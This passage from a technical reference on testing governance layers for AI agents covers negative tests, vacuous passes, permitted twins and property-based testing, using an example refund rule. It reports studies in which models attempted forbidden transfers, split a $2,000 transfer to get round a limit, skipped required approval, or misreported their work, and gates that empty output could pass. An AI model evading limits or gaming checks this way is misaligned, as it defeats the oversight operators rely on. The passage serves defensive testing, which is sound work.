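The obvious way to test R2 is to attempt a $900 refund without approval and check whether the money goes out. To rule out a pass for the wrong reason, the test also has to show that the agent made the call, that R2 blocked it, and that the tester would have noticed a payment.

### A negative test for R2

The tester first removes every other obstacle to the refund and then makes the forbidden call:

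1. Start a test copy of the payment service and check that its ledger contains no refunds.
2. Create an order for $950, paid with a working card and since returned, so that the payment service has no reason of its own to refuse $900.
3. Check that the approval record has no entry for this refund.
4. Load the policy, note its version, and make sure the layer is enforcing the policy and not just observing.
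5. Replace the model behind the payments agent with a script that always produces the same tool call: issue_refund, for this order and $900.
6. Run the agent, and wait until the payment service has worked through its queue.

If the script ran as the triage agent, R1 would also forbid the call, and a layer that stops at the first broken rule might never check R2.

The script replaces only the model. The agent's own program, the tool wrapper and the layer are the same as in production, so the call takes its usual route. A tester who sent the request straight to the decision point would learn that it returns "deny", but not whether the wrapper then blocks the call.

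The tester then checks four things, each from a different place:

- **The attempt.** The interception point received one issue_refund call for $900 on this order.
- **The decision and its reason.** The decision point answered "deny" and cited R2 and no other rule.
- **The effect.** The payment service received no request, and its ledger still shows no refund.
- **The record.** The layer's log has one denial for this call, with the rule and the policy version.

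Any one of these can look right while the test has gone wrong. In observe mode the decision and the record are both correct, and the $900 goes out anyway. If the payment service is down, no money moves, whatever the layer decided. If the layer denies the call but loses the record, the customer's money is safe, but nobody can later find out that an agent tried to pay it. (A further check, covered in the worked case later, compares the request the layer judged with the one the tool received.)

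### Why a script makes the call

A live model may never attempt the forbidden action. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two older open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, control of a simulated bank account with a $1,000 limit per transfer. Mistral never tried to exceed the limit in the baseline scenarios, so those runs could not have shown whether a governance layer would block such a transfer.

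Tempting a model to cross a boundary tests that boundary only some of the time. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) describes a governance system for agents that develop trading strategies. In one stress test, an agent could save time by building a dataset before the necessary review and approval. It did so in 22 of 30 runs, and the other eight did not test that boundary. The paper therefore counts how often an agent faced the temptation, how often it gave in, and how often a violation got through. To test a different boundary, the researchers themselves swapped in a modified strategy after approval and checked whether the old approval still let it through.

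A script makes the same forbidden call with the same arguments every time, so a changed result points to a change in the layer or its surroundings. *NAQD Env* (Abouzahra, 2026) uses scripted agents to check a simulated benchmark for agents whose permissions can change partway through a task. One scripted agent, which always proposed to go ahead, produced violations in all 30 scenarios with the benchmark's gate off and in none with it on. Since the agent's behaviour was fixed, the gate accounts for the whole difference.

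*Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026) extends this by sending a fixed set of sixteen calls, each of which would change something, through three kinds of control. The first let every call through. The second relied on a verifier to judge whether a call was valid. The test supplied the verifier with perfect judgments, so any failure had to come from the surrounding code. The third asked the user to confirm.

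| Control | Invalid calls blocked | Valid calls approved | Confirmed calls executed | Declined calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Perfect verifier | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| User confirmation | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Calls that users had confirmed or declined revealed that the verifier ignored consent. A test with only valid and invalid calls would have given it a perfect score.

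The same paper reports a problem that this kind of test can miss. Two of its studies used an earlier version of the code, which routed calls consistently but showed the user only the tool's name when asking for confirmation. At the refund desk, a human would approve "issue_refund" without seeing the $900. A test of R2 should also check what the approver saw.

A script is better than a live model for testing whether R2 stops a particular call, because a live model might never make the call, leaving R2 untested. But scripts cover only the cases their writers thought of, so live agents are still useful in testing, as a later section explains.

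### Attempts and effects

Yu and colleagues ran their bank in two modes. In one, the software blocked forbidden transfers, and they counted how often a model attempted one. In the other, forbidden transfers went through, and they counted how often money moved.

One example is a request to move $2,000. With no tools, the model refused in text and cited the limit. With tools and blocking on, it tried to send the full $2,000 and the software stopped it. With blocking off, it sent $1,000 twice, which the bank's policy also forbids.

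When the request required some arithmetic first, Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of runs in the blocking mode, and completed one in 41% of runs in the other. The models are old, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents, but they illustrate the difference between counting attempts and counting completed transfers. With blocking on, no forbidden transfer completes, so a tester who looked only at the ledger would miss these attempts and conclude that the model was well behaved.

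The gap between 82% and 41% is less informative than it looks. The two figures come from separate runs, so the difference isn't a count of blocked attempts. The paper also gives the sample size as 50 in one place and 100 in another. Forty-one violations would be 82% of 50 runs or 41% of 100, so the halving could be due only to different denominators.

The case for counting separately doesn't depend on that gap. The number of attempts describes the agent, while the number of effects describes the agent and the layer together. Abouzahra reports the two side by side so that nobody credits the model with protection that came from the gate. In a scripted test, the tester already knows how many attempts to expect, and the combination of attempt and effect narrows down what happened:

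| | No refund in the ledger | Refund in the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| **The call reached the layer** | The layer may have stopped it. Check the reason. | The layer failed to enforce R2. |
| **No call reached the layer** | The test exercised nothing. | The money left by a route the layer doesn't cover. |

The bottom right cell is the most alarming, and a tester who relied on the layer's log would never see it.

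### Five kinds of vacuous pass

| Why the test passes | At the refund desk | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody attempted the action. | The script crashes before it makes the call. | Require one matching call at the interception point. |
| The action failed for an unrelated reason. | The script misspells the argument "amount". | Require a denial that cites R2. |
| The effect happened where nobody looked. | The payment service pays refunds overnight, and the test reads the ledger at once. | Run a positive control. |
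| The layer denies everything. | The policy file failed to load, and the layer fails closed. | Run a permitted twin. |
| An error dropped out of the count. | The test timed out, and the report lists it as skipped. | Make the results add up to the number of planned tests. |

Well-known benchmarks have given agents credit for tasks they never attempted. τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, scores an agent largely by the final state of a database. In one task, the agent should refuse to refund a non-refundable plane ticket. An agent that never starts leaves the database unchanged, just as a correct refusal does, so both can pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail ones.

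*MultiVerse* (2026), a newer benchmark, reports the same check. An agent that gave one fixed, uninformative reply and called no tools passed none of its 397 validation tasks. A tester can run this check on negative tests by replacing the script with one that makes no calls. Every negative test should then fail, and any that still passes wasn't checking for an attempt.

Unrelated failures are easy to count as successes, because the forbidden action didn't happen. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks agents' tool calls against formally verified rules. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, it stopped 1,702 calls, but 72 of these stops, about 4%, were due to faults in the connecting software or the infrastructure. A tester who checked only whether the calls ran would have credited the rules with all 1,702. The share could be much higher in a small suite, where one misspelt argument can affect every test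 copied from the same template. A fail-closed layer adds another source of false passes, because a decision point that times out also stops the refund, although its denial can't accurately cite R2.

Only a positive control will reveal that an effect happens outside what the test monitors, and the control covers only the route the refund normally takes. Other routes, such as store credit, need the coverage test described earlier.

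An agent, like a layer, can satisfy any prohibition by refusing everything. Another of Abouzahra's scripted agents declined every action. In 30 scenarios, it executed nothing unsafe but never did the whole task correctly.

Some errors are unavoidable in a large study, and excluding them can be reasonable if the report says how many there were. Cartagena and Teixeira planned 17,496 runs in their study of model refusals, excluded 76 (0.4%) that ended in errors, and reported both figures. Those 76 were too few to change much. But if twelve of 200 negative tests crash and the rest pass, the published result should be "188 of 200" rather than "188 of 188", because a crash is no evidence that R2 works.

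### Permitted twins and positive controls

In *Doc2Harness*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026) built positive controls into a benchmark of 328 test cases. They asked 19 models to each write a complete harness, the software that runs a coding agent and controls its tools, files and permissions. A scripted stand-in for a model then drove each harness through every case. They observed the requests sent to the model, the files on disk, the program's exit code and its printed output.

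In one test case, the harness must keep the agent's file-reading tool inside a working folder. The script requests a read of a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) whose target is outside the folder. The case passes if the target's contents never appear in a request to the model, so a harness whose reading tool can't read any file would also pass.

Ge and colleagues use three kinds of control to rule out such explanations:

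- **Channel.** Read an ordinary file inside the folder. If its contents don't reach the model either, the test is watching a channel that carries nothing.
- **Same form.** Open the same link through the command line, which this restriction doesn't cover. If that also fails, the link or the file may be broken.
- **Reverse.** Read a link that points to a file inside the folder, which is legitimate. If the harness refuses, it is blocking all links and not just those that lead outside.

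If a control fails, every test that depends on it counts as a failure, whatever its own result. The controls don't count towards the score. In the link case, the reverse control also serves as the channel control, because a successful read shows that contents can reach the model.

Of the 328 cases, 130 have at least one control: 114 have one, 15 have two and one has three. Related cases can share a control, which reduces the work, and the most widely shared one covers six cases. Ge and colleagues do not report how many verdicts the controls changed, so the paper is better evidence for how to build controls than for how often they matter.

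The reverse control is what this reference calls a permitted twin. R2 needs two of them, because it forbids a refund only if the amount is above $500 and no human has approved it. One twin adds an approval and the other lowers the amount. With a positive control, that makes four runs:

| | Negative test | Twin with approval | Twin with smaller amount | Positive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund requested | $900 | $900 | $400 | $900 |
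| Approval on record | No | Yes | No | No |
| R2 | On | On | On | Off |
| Expected decision | Deny, citing R2 | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Expected ledger entry | None | $900 | $400 | $900 |

Each of the last three runs differs from the negative test in exactly one respect. If the results match the table, the approval, the amount and the rule each affect the outcome. Without the first twin, a layer that capped all refunds at $500 would pass. Without the second, a layer that required approval for every refund would also pass.

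Every run should start from a fresh copy of the data. Otherwise one run might pay $900 on the $950 order, and the payment service would refuse the next $900 because only $50 was left. The positive control, which turns R2 off, should run in a test environment. The policy version in the record helps confirm that R2 was back on afterwards.

Ge and colleagues tested other people's software from the outside, so their controls changed the input or the route. An operator who can change the policy can make a more direct comparison by switching off the rule itself. The controls for the trading system in *Reliable Before Profitable* worked like permitted twins. They were two authorised calls, and both succeeded with every restriction in force.

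The code that labels actions as forbidden also needs to be tested on permitted actions. Cartagena and Teixeira included two legitimate requests in each of their six fields to measure how often their scoring rules wrongly flagged acceptable behaviour. Code that labels every refund a violation would catch every forbidden refund, but it would be useless because it would also flag every permitted one.

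### Vacuity in model checking

Hardware engineers met this problem long before AI agents existed. In model checking, a program explores every state a design, such as a chip, can reach to determine whether a formula always holds. Suppose the formula is "whenever a request arrives, an acknowledgement follows". If a design mistake keeps requests from ever arriving, the formula is true, but the engineer has learned nothing about acknowledgements.

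*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) traces the first formal definition of a vacuous pass to Beatty and Bryant in 1994, who called it "antecedent failure". The formula "if p then q" passes because p never occurs. Beer, Ben-David and colleagues at IBM extended the idea to more complex formulas in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in Temporal Model Checking* (2001). In their experience, about 20% of formulas passed vacuously during the first verification runs of a new hardware design. These passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the formula or the assumptions about the design's surroundings.

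In the formal test, a formula that is true of a design is vacuous in one of its parts if it stays true whatever replaces that part. Nobody can try every replacement, but Kupferman and Vardi showed in *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking* (2003) that one is enough when the part occurs only once. The engineer replaces the part with "true" or "false", whichever makes the whole formula harder to satisfy.

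R2 has the right shape for this. Let p mean "this call requests an unapproved refund above $500" and q mean "the layer denies this call". The rule is then

always (p → q).

Replacing q with "false" gives "always (p → false)", which means "p never happens". If this is true of a test run, nobody attempted a forbidden refund. Replacing p with "true" gives "always q", which means the layer denies every call. If that is true, the layer would pass with any rule in place of R2.

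This substitution test detects only two of the five vacuous passes. Checking for an attempt rules out the first, and a permitted twin rules out the second. The other three come from problems a model checker doesn't face, because it works on a complete description of the design. A tester at the refund desk has only logs and a ledger, which can be incomplete or refer to the wrong thing.

People disagree about what the substitution test should count as vacuous when a part occurs several times in a formula. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* also shows that the simple definition can give a different answer after an irrelevant change to the design. R2 is simple enough to avoid most of these problems. The section on zero violations covers tools that search a policy for rules that can never apply, and the next section covers randomly generated tests, which often fail to meet a rule's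 condition.

### Vacuous checks in shipped software

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) looks for this fault in software that checks agents' work. In its system, an agent repeats a task until a separate program, called a gate, accepts the result or the agent runs out of attempts. The gates check finished work, such as a corrected ledger or a contract, rather than decide what an agent has permission to do. The paper's error rates therefore don't directly apply to governance layers, but the way its checks failed is relevant to anyone writing negative tests.

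A gate tests whether the files an agent was supposed to produce meet some condition. Bhardwaj and colleagues call the gate vacuous if it passes when those files are missing or empty. An agent can pass such a gate on its first attempt by deleting its work.

One gate checked a set of accounts by requiring debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty ledger would pass, since its debits and credits are both zero and it has no uncategorized transactions. The instructions prohibited deleting rows, but the gate didn't check whether the agent had deleted any. The repaired version keeps a list of the original transactions and requires all of them to be in the ledger.

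Another gate was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It searched the document for citations to the law reports listed in a reference file and checked each one it found. An invented case cited as "500 F.3d 100" passed because the file didn't list F.3d, so the search never found the citation. The gate was weakest against the citations most likely to be fake. A test of R2 could make the same mistake by searching the ledger only for refunds that have an entry in the approval record.

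The system came with a catalogue of 69 tasks, and Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 defects in its gates, all in code that had passed review and shipped. They describe all 47 as vacuity, but their own breakdown is more varied:

| Defect | Number |
|---|---|
| The gate accepted defective work. | 20 |
| The gate still accepted defective work after a partial repair. | 14 |
| The gate reported that it couldn't judge work it should have rejected. | 11 |
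| The gate rejected good work. | 2 |

The last two rows describe faults other than accepting an empty file, so 34 is probably a better count of gates that let bad work through.

To measure the gates, the team took work that the gates had accepted and made 233 altered copies (mutants of the work, not of the checking code). The gates gave no verdict on 84 of them, or 36%. Many gates reported "could not judge" when a file was empty or malformed, although this is a good reason to reject it. These difficult cases were then left out of the denominator, which made the rate of wrongly accepted work look perfect.

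The team solved this by reserving "could not judge" for faults in the check itself, such as a missing reference file. An empty file from the agent now counts as a rejection. The same distinction is useful at the refund desk. The test fails if the script made no call. If the ledger is unreachable, the test has no result, which does not count as a pass.

A similar omission had hidden entire tasks. The measuring software could read only one kind of gate, so 24 tasks with other kinds produced no verdict and appeared in no total, not even as errors. After the repair, the study covered 57 tasks instead of 34, and the test run now fails if a task that should produce a verdict doesn't.

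With these faults fixed, the gates accepted none of the team's 171 deliberately spoiled copies. But those copies were all empty, blank or full of filler, which the team had already repaired the gates to catch, so the result showed little about other kinds of damage. Bhardwaj and colleagues then froze the gates and tried subtler damage that kept a file's structure but removed its content. The gates accepted 14 of 60 such copies (23.3%), including a data-processing agreement with every required heading and nothing underneath.

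They also searched the 2,811 test functions in their own system's 222 test files and found 14 that could pass without checking anything. Three were security tests. One of these required that no tool accept a file path, and it still passed when the team prevented the system from registering any tools.

These tests went wrong in two ways. Some looped through a list and checked each item, so an empty list meant no checks. Others collected the bad items and required that collection to be empty, so they also passed when the original list was empty. The second kind is harder to spot because the check always runs. The team's first search tool missed it, and someone who had spent the day fixing this fault elsewhere wrote one of the 14 tests that same day.

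A test of R1 could easily have the same problem. It would probably load the forbidden pairs from a file and try each one. If the file failed to load, the test would try nothing and pass. One line that requires the list to contain six pairs before trying any of them would prevent this.

The team also nearly published a false result because an effect had happened in the wrong place. One company's agent seemed to fail every task while three others succeeded. The software had automatically refused some of the agent's requests to write files, and the agent had put the files it did write in a folder the gate never read. The agent had reported "Created and verified". This mistake made the agent look worse than it was, but in a negative test, a forbidden file written to the wrong folder would make the layer look better than it was.

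Finally, a positive control is only as reliable as the stand-ins it uses. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested an installer against a fake version of Python that reported success for every installation. The test passed, although many real systems refused the same installation. The researchers call this self-attestation, meaning that the thing under test supplies the answer to the check. At the refund desk, a fake payment service that returns "paid" for every request would make the positive control succeed even with a misspelt argument or a nonexistent order. The fake service has to refuse whatever the real one refuses, which the tester can check by sending both the same bad requests.

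## Generating test cases from a rule

The $900 test covers only one amount, written one way, on one order. A layer could stop that refund and still let $500.01 through. Nobody can write out every refund that R2 forbids, but with property-based testing, a tester can state the rule once and have a program generate refunds that might break it.

### Properties, generators and counterexamples

Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, define a property as a condition that must hold for every input in a stated range. They write it as

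for every x: pre(x) → P(x, f(x)),

where x is the input, f(x) is the program's output, and pre(x) picks out the inputs that the property is about. The formula "always (p → q)" in the previous section has this form. For R2, x is a refund request together with the approvals on record.

A generator supplies the inputs. The testing library draws one, runs the program, checks the result with an oracle, and repeats until a check fails or it has run a set number of cases. An input that fails the check is a counterexample. QuickCheck, which introduced the method for the language Haskell in 2000, and Hypothesis, a similar library for Python, both run 100 cases by default.

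The first counterexample is often long and full of irrelevant detail. Suppose the layer stores only an agent's last ten calls, so it eventually drops the one in which the support agent opened a customer's record. The library might find this flaw with a sequence of 31 calls. It then shrinks the sequence by repeatedly deleting a call or simplifying an argument, keeping each change if the test still fails. It could end up with twelve calls: one record read, ten order lookups and one email to a courier. The number of lookups shows the tester how many calls the layer stores.

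Shrinking can also produce a counterexample that points to a fault that doesn't exist. If the library deletes the order that a refund refers to, the layer may refuse the refund because the order is missing, and a test that requires a denial citing R2 still fails. The shrinking code therefore has to respect the same constraints as the generator.

### R1, R2 and R3 as properties

```
R1  for every agent, tool and arguments:
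        if the tool is not on the agent's list:
            expect DENY citing R1, and the tool does not run
        else:
            expect no denial citing R1

R2  for every refund by payments, with any amount and approvals:
        if amount > 500 and no human approved this refund beforehand:
            expect DENY citing R2, and no money moves
        else:
            expect ALLOW

R3  for every sequence of calls by support to its own tools:
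        opened = empty set
        for each call in the sequence:
            if it is send_email and opened holds anyone but the recipient:
                expect DENY citing R3, and no email goes out
            else:
                expect ALLOW
            if it is read_customer:
                add that customer to opened
```

The "else" branches are the permitted twins of the forbidden cases. Without them, any case outside the rule's condition would pass automatically. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), which tests checks on agents' tool calls, counts a policy condition as true wherever it doesn't apply. This defines violations correctly, but a high pass rate may come mostly from cases where the condition doesn't apply.

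R1 has twelve pairs of agent and tool, so a loop can try them all. Random values are useful only for the arguments, in case an unusual one gets a forbidden call through.

R3 is a stateful property because the right answer for one call depends on the calls before it. The test keeps its own list of whose records the agent has opened and compares it with the layer's stored state at every step. Other policies require the test to track more. *LEANGUARD* lists several things that can determine whether an action is permitted, including what the agent has already shown the user and whether it has tried the operation before.

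Like the scripted $900 test, the properties for R2 and R3 use only agents and tools that R1 allows. Every violating call in the *AgentPolicyForge* benchmark also uses a permitted tool.

### Why random calls mostly miss the rule

Suppose a simple generator draws five calls for the support agent, each equally likely to use any of the four tools. R3 can forbid something only if a record read comes before an email. There are two ways for that not to happen:

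- The sequence has no read at all. The probability is (3/4)⁵ = 243/1,024.
- It has a read, but no email after the first one. The first read can be in any of five places. Each call before it is something other than a read, and each call after it is something other than an email, so each place has probability 1/4 × (3/4)⁴ = 81/1,024. The five places together give 405/1,024.

Of the 1,024 sequences, 648 (about 63%) contain no read followed later by an email, so their passes provide no evidence about R3. If the generator also picks one of the three agents at random for each sequence, the share that can test R3 drops from 37% to 12%, because only support may open a record.

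Longer sequences help because 76% of ten-call sequences meet the condition. They are also needed to find some faults, such as the twelve-call counterexample above, which a generator limited to five calls cannot produce.

Amounts are worse. Suppose the generator draws 1,000 unapproved refunds in whole dollars from $0 to $1,000,000. Two of the 1,000,001 possible values are next to the limit ($500 and $501), so the chance of drawing at least one of them is

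1 − (1 − 2/1,000,001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.2%.

If a programmer writes "at least $500" where R2 has "above $500", the layer gives the wrong result only at exactly $500, and about 999 in 1,000 runs of the generator would miss the error. The generator would catch a limit of $5,000 typed in place of $500 in about 99% of runs, because 4,500 of the possible amounts reveal that mistake. In about 61% of runs, it draws no permitted amount ($500 or less), so those runs couldn't expose a layer that refuses every refund. It draws only whole dollars, so it never tries $500.01, the smallest amount that R2 forbids.

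*Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (Ng, Mittelman and colleagues, 2026) separates three qualities of a generator. A generator is sound if every value it produces meets the intended condition, and complete if it can produce every value that meets it. Its distribution is how often it produces each value. One example in the paper generates a whole number by tossing a coin until it lands heads and counting the tails. This generator can produce any whole number, but the average is 1. If it were used to generate refund amounts in dollars, it would exceed $500 less than once in 10¹⁵⁰ draws.

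### Building the condition into the generator

The remedy is to construct cases that meet the condition instead of waiting for them to turn up. For R2, the generator could combine six kinds of amount with four kinds of approval, each equally likely:

| Amount | Approval on record |
|---|---|
| $499.99 | None |
| $500.00 | For another order |
| $500.01 | For this refund, entered by the payments agent |
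| $501.00 | For this refund, entered by a human beforehand |
| Random, up to $500 | |
| Random, above $500 | |

The generator then creates a returned order large enough to cover the refund. Half the amounts are above the limit and three of the four approvals are missing or invalid, so R2 forbids 3/8 of the cases. The layer should allow the rest. Switching R2 off as a positive control should make the test fail within a few cases.

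A run of 100 random cases has about a 30% chance of missing at least one of the 24 combinations. A run of 1,000 makes that chance negligible, or the tester can loop through all 24 and randomize only the amounts.

For R3, the generator starts with a few random calls, opens customer A's record, adds up to 20 more calls, and finishes with an email. It picks the recipient from A, another customer, a courier, and an address one letter away from A's. Every sequence therefore meets the rule's condition. Some sequences should have only order lookups between the record read and the email, because another read would hide the fault in a layer that stores a read for only ten calls. If support's three tools are equally likely, a random stretch of ten calls has only a (2/3)¹⁰ chance, or 1.7%, of containing no further record read.

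The test should also report what share of its cases met the rule's condition, and fail if the share is too low. QuickCheck has functions for labelling cases, setting a minimum share, and failing a property that falls short. Hypothesis can also count labelled cases, and since February 2024 it has recorded how often each of a test's assumptions held, so other tools can warn when an assumption never held.

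A required minimum share of relevant cases can cause false failures if it is too close to the share the generator produces on average. *Metatesting your property-based tests* (2021) describes a test that required at least 10% of its cases to be relevant. One run reached 8% and failed, although the program had not changed. At the refund desk, a tester who kept the five-call generator and required 30 relevant sequences out of 100 would see about one run in fifteen fail by chance. It is better to improve the generator so that nearly every sequence meets the condition by construction. A run will then fall below a 50% minimum only if somebody breaks the generator.

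### Discarded cases

A tester can also keep the simple generator and discard the irrelevant cases. If the test uses an ordinary "if" and does nothing when the condition is false, the library counts each irrelevant case as a pass. QuickCheck and Hypothesis both let a test mark such a case as discarded instead, so that it doesn't count towards the 100.

QuickCheck allows ten discards for each success it needs, so by default it gives up after 1,000 discards and reports this. Hypothesis draws a replacement for each discarded case. It used to stop after ten times the requested number of cases, but since January 2026, according to its *Changelog*, it stops only when there is 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of cases would meet the condition. Some libraries are stricter. Kotest, a library for Kotlin, fails a test by default if more than 10% of its cases are discarded, according to Kotest's *property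 test assumptions*.

Discarding works well enough for the five-call sequences. Hypothesis would draw about 270 sequences to get 100 relevant ones, and QuickCheck would be far from its discard limit. Kotest would fail the test, which would prompt the tester to write a better generator. Discarding is impractical for the $500 boundary because only one whole-dollar amount in 500,000 qualifies.

Discarding a case because of what the program under test did with it is also risky. Naziri and colleagues give the example of a PostgreSQL test that discards every query the server rejects, and so can't detect a server that wrongly rejects valid queries. *Generating provably solvable instances for testing solvers* (2026), a post by the creator of Hypothesis, raises a similar concern about a test that keeps only the puzzles a solver reports solving, and recommends generating puzzles that certainly have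 a solution. For the same reason, the R3 property above requires every permitted record read to succeed. If the test discarded sequences in which the layer refused such a read, a layer that refused every read would never fail it.

### Cedar's randomised testing

Cedar is Amazon's open-source language for writing authorisation policies. To check whether somebody may do something, an application queries Cedar's engine, which allows the action if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team tested it.

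They first wrote a simple model of the engine and related components in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The model has 1,673 lines, compared with 15,693 in the production code. They proved several properties of the model, including that a matching "forbid" always wins. Then they generated random policies, data and requests and ran them through both the model and the production code. Any disagreement meant a bug in one or the other. They also tested some properties of the production code directly, especially for parts without a model. Each test ran for six hours a day, and most tried millions of inputs.

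Generating the policy, data and request independently produced policies that tended to mention things missing from the data, so the tests mostly exercised error-handling code. The team instead generated a schema first (a description of what kinds of users, actions and resources exist), then data that fits it, then policies and requests that refer to the data. Even so, 35.5% of the generated conditions were simply "true" or "false". An additional generator reduced that to 9.7%. Line coverage, the share of code that runs during testing, was already complete, so it had not revealed the problem.

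The tests found 21 bugs:

| Test | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Production engine agrees with the model | 6 |
| Production policy checker agrees with the model | 4 |
| Printing a policy and reading it back gives the same policy | 6 |
| The same, with automatic formatting in between | 2 |
| Policies that pass the checker never cause type errors | 3 |

One version of the engine test combined several permit and forbid policies in each case, and it found nothing. The six disagreements in the first row were about details such as the length of a string or the format of an internet address, and in one of them the model was wrong. A governance layer will probably also have more faults in how it reads an argument than in how it combines its rules.

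Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the tests missed despite running millions of inputs a day. Three needed inputs that the generators never produced or were very unlikely to produce, three involved malformed inputs that the generators didn't systematically make, and three were in functions that no test called. One of the first three was in the operator that decides whether a user belongs to a group. A rule such as "interns may not create lists" depends on that operator.

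Good generators take a lot of work to build. According to Ng and colleagues, Cedar's took about six months to reach a working draft of 5,400 lines, and the team has made 152 changes to it since. Ng and colleagues tried to automate this work by having Claude Opus 5.0 restate the policy checker's logic as 159 formal relations and prove that these matched the original. A program then derived a new generator from the relations in under a minute.

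They also proved facts about the new generator for which sampling could only give evidence. For example, at least 27% of its schemas allow more than one combination of user type, action and resource type, provided the settings permit such schemas. A proof like this replaces the minimum share in a test report, and it can't fail by chance. It isn't necessary for the refund desk, which has only 24 combinations, but it might be for a layer with its own policy language.

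### Metamorphic properties

A metamorphic property states how the answers to two related test cases should compare, so a tester can use it to check generated cases without knowing the right answers. In an example from *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), a model judging whether one sentence follows from another gave different answers to two wordings of the same question, so at least one answer was wrong.

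For a governance layer, the starting point is a call that it already denies, such as the $900 refund without approval:

| Change | Required result |
|---|---|
| Reword the reason for the refund. | Still denied |
| Write the amount as "900", 900.00 or 9e2. | Still denied |
| Put the arguments in a different order. | Still denied |
| List the policy's rules in a different order. | Still denied |
| Raise the amount to $901, or to $900 billion. | Still denied |
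| Add another prohibition. | Still denied |

Rewording is an unreliable test for language models. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports on about 560,000 metamorphic tests of three older models and warns that a paraphrase can change the meaning by accident, so two different answers may both be right. The same problem arises if a model makes the layer's decisions. But when fixed code enforces R2, any change in the decision after a rewording is a fault, because the rule depends only on the amount and the approval.

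Changing the encoding tests whether the layer and the tool read a value the same way. If the layer doesn't recognise "900" as a number, it may skip R2 while the payment service converts the value and pays the refund. Cedar's production code and model disagreed in this way about internet addresses with numbers in octal (base 8), which the code accepted and the model didn't. In octal, 010 means eight, so a program that ignores the leading zero would read a different address. The layer may refuse an encoding it can't read, since the property only requires that it not allow the refund. A call's form can also depend on where the layer intercepts it, so Shaw sent 1,360 generated cases through all four of Oathpost's interception points.

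Reordering calls needs more care when a rule depends on earlier calls. Swapping two order lookups should change nothing, but moving an email ahead of the record read makes the email legitimate under R3. The generator may swap only calls whose order doesn't matter to any rule.

A new prohibition must never make the layer allow more, but for stateful rules this principle applies only to decisions about the same call after the same history. Suppose the shop bans the support agent from reading customer records. Under the old policy, the agent reads a record and R3 then stops its email to the courier. Under the new one, the layer refuses the read, so R3 no longer applies and the email goes out. A test that compared the two runs call by call would report a fault, even though nothing has leaked.

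A prohibition can satisfy this property and still do nothing. Cedar leaves a policy out of its decision if evaluating it causes an error. If somebody wrote R2 as a "forbid" policy and misspelt "amount", any "permit" policy for refunds would therefore allow the $900 refund. Cedar's policy checker is meant to catch such mistakes in advance. Each new prohibition also needs an ordinary negative test to show that it denies at least one call.

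Another useful change is to split a refund, as the dishonest customer did earlier. A test that requires splitting to make no difference will correctly fail, even though the layer enforces R2 exactly as written.

### Properties written by language models

Language models can write the property, the generator and the oracle from a program's documentation. In October 2026, Naziri and colleagues tested how well this works by comparing two tools on ten large programs, including databases, compilers and machine-learning libraries. Proptest-AI prompts a model with the documentation to write tests. Agentic-PBT uses a coding agent that also reads the code, runs the tests it writes, and revises any whose failure it considers a false alarm.

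Most of the failures were false alarms. The researchers sampled 30 distinct failures from each tool, with Claude Opus 5 as the model, and judged whether each was a real fault. Nine of Agentic-PBT's failures and four of Proptest-AI's were real, so the false-alarm rates were 70% and 87%. The samples are too small to show that one tool is better than the other.

These rates are possible even if most of the properties were correct. *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023) checked assertions written by earlier models and found that between 74% and 83% were sound. But correct properties usually pass on mature software, while wrong ones tend to fail. If 80 of 100 properties are correct, real bugs break five of those, and all 20 wrong properties fail, then 20 of the 25 failures are false alarms.

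Sorting the failures made a large difference. An AI agent filtered the failures from a longer campaign, and the researchers read and reproduced the remaining candidates before filing 180 bug reports. Developers have confirmed 109, rejected three, and not yet answered the rest. Of the 180 reports, 156 were for wrong results rather than crashes or hangs, so only a test with a proper oracle could have found them.

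The study gives no overall rate of missed faults, and nobody knows how many faults the ten programs contain. The nearest evidence is a comparison, on two compilers, of Agentic-PBT with MetaMut and GrayC, tools that specialise in making compilers crash. MetaMut found 23 crashes and GrayC found four. Agentic-PBT missed all of these but found four others. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Agentic-PBT, whose tests weren't designed to find crashes and covered only 30 features of each compiler.

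The results are also only indirect evidence about prohibitions. Only about 6% of Agentic-PBT's tests checked that a program rejects something.

At the refund desk, a false alarm would waste an afternoon, but a property that is too lenient would do more harm because no test would fail. A model might write R2's condition as "no approval on record" and leave out "for that refund". A faulty layer that allowed a $900 refund with an approval for another order would then pass the test. Somebody should compare each generated property with the written rule, and preferably not with the layer's code, which may contain the same mistake.

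The generator needs checking too. In one case, Agentic-PBT reported a failure in a PyTorch function, but its final test no longer produced the inputs that caused the failure. An agent testing R2 might similarly decide that an amount written as text isn't a valid input and exclude such amounts from the generator, removing the only cases that could reveal the fault. Naziri and colleagues recommend that these tools record the inputs they exclude.

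## Testing with a live agent under pressure

Scripts and generators make forbidden calls reliably, but someone has to think of each kind of call beforehand. A live agent chooses its own calls, so the payments agent, given an angry customer, a returned $950 order and no approval, may try something that isn't in any script. Live tests are slower than scripted ones and their results vary more, so they are most useful for finding cases that scripts can then repeat.

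### What a live agent adds

A live agent sometimes finds arguments and sequences that nobody wrote down. One example is the split transfer in Yu and colleagues' simulated bank. A tester writing a script for the $1,000 limit might well have tried only a single payment above it.

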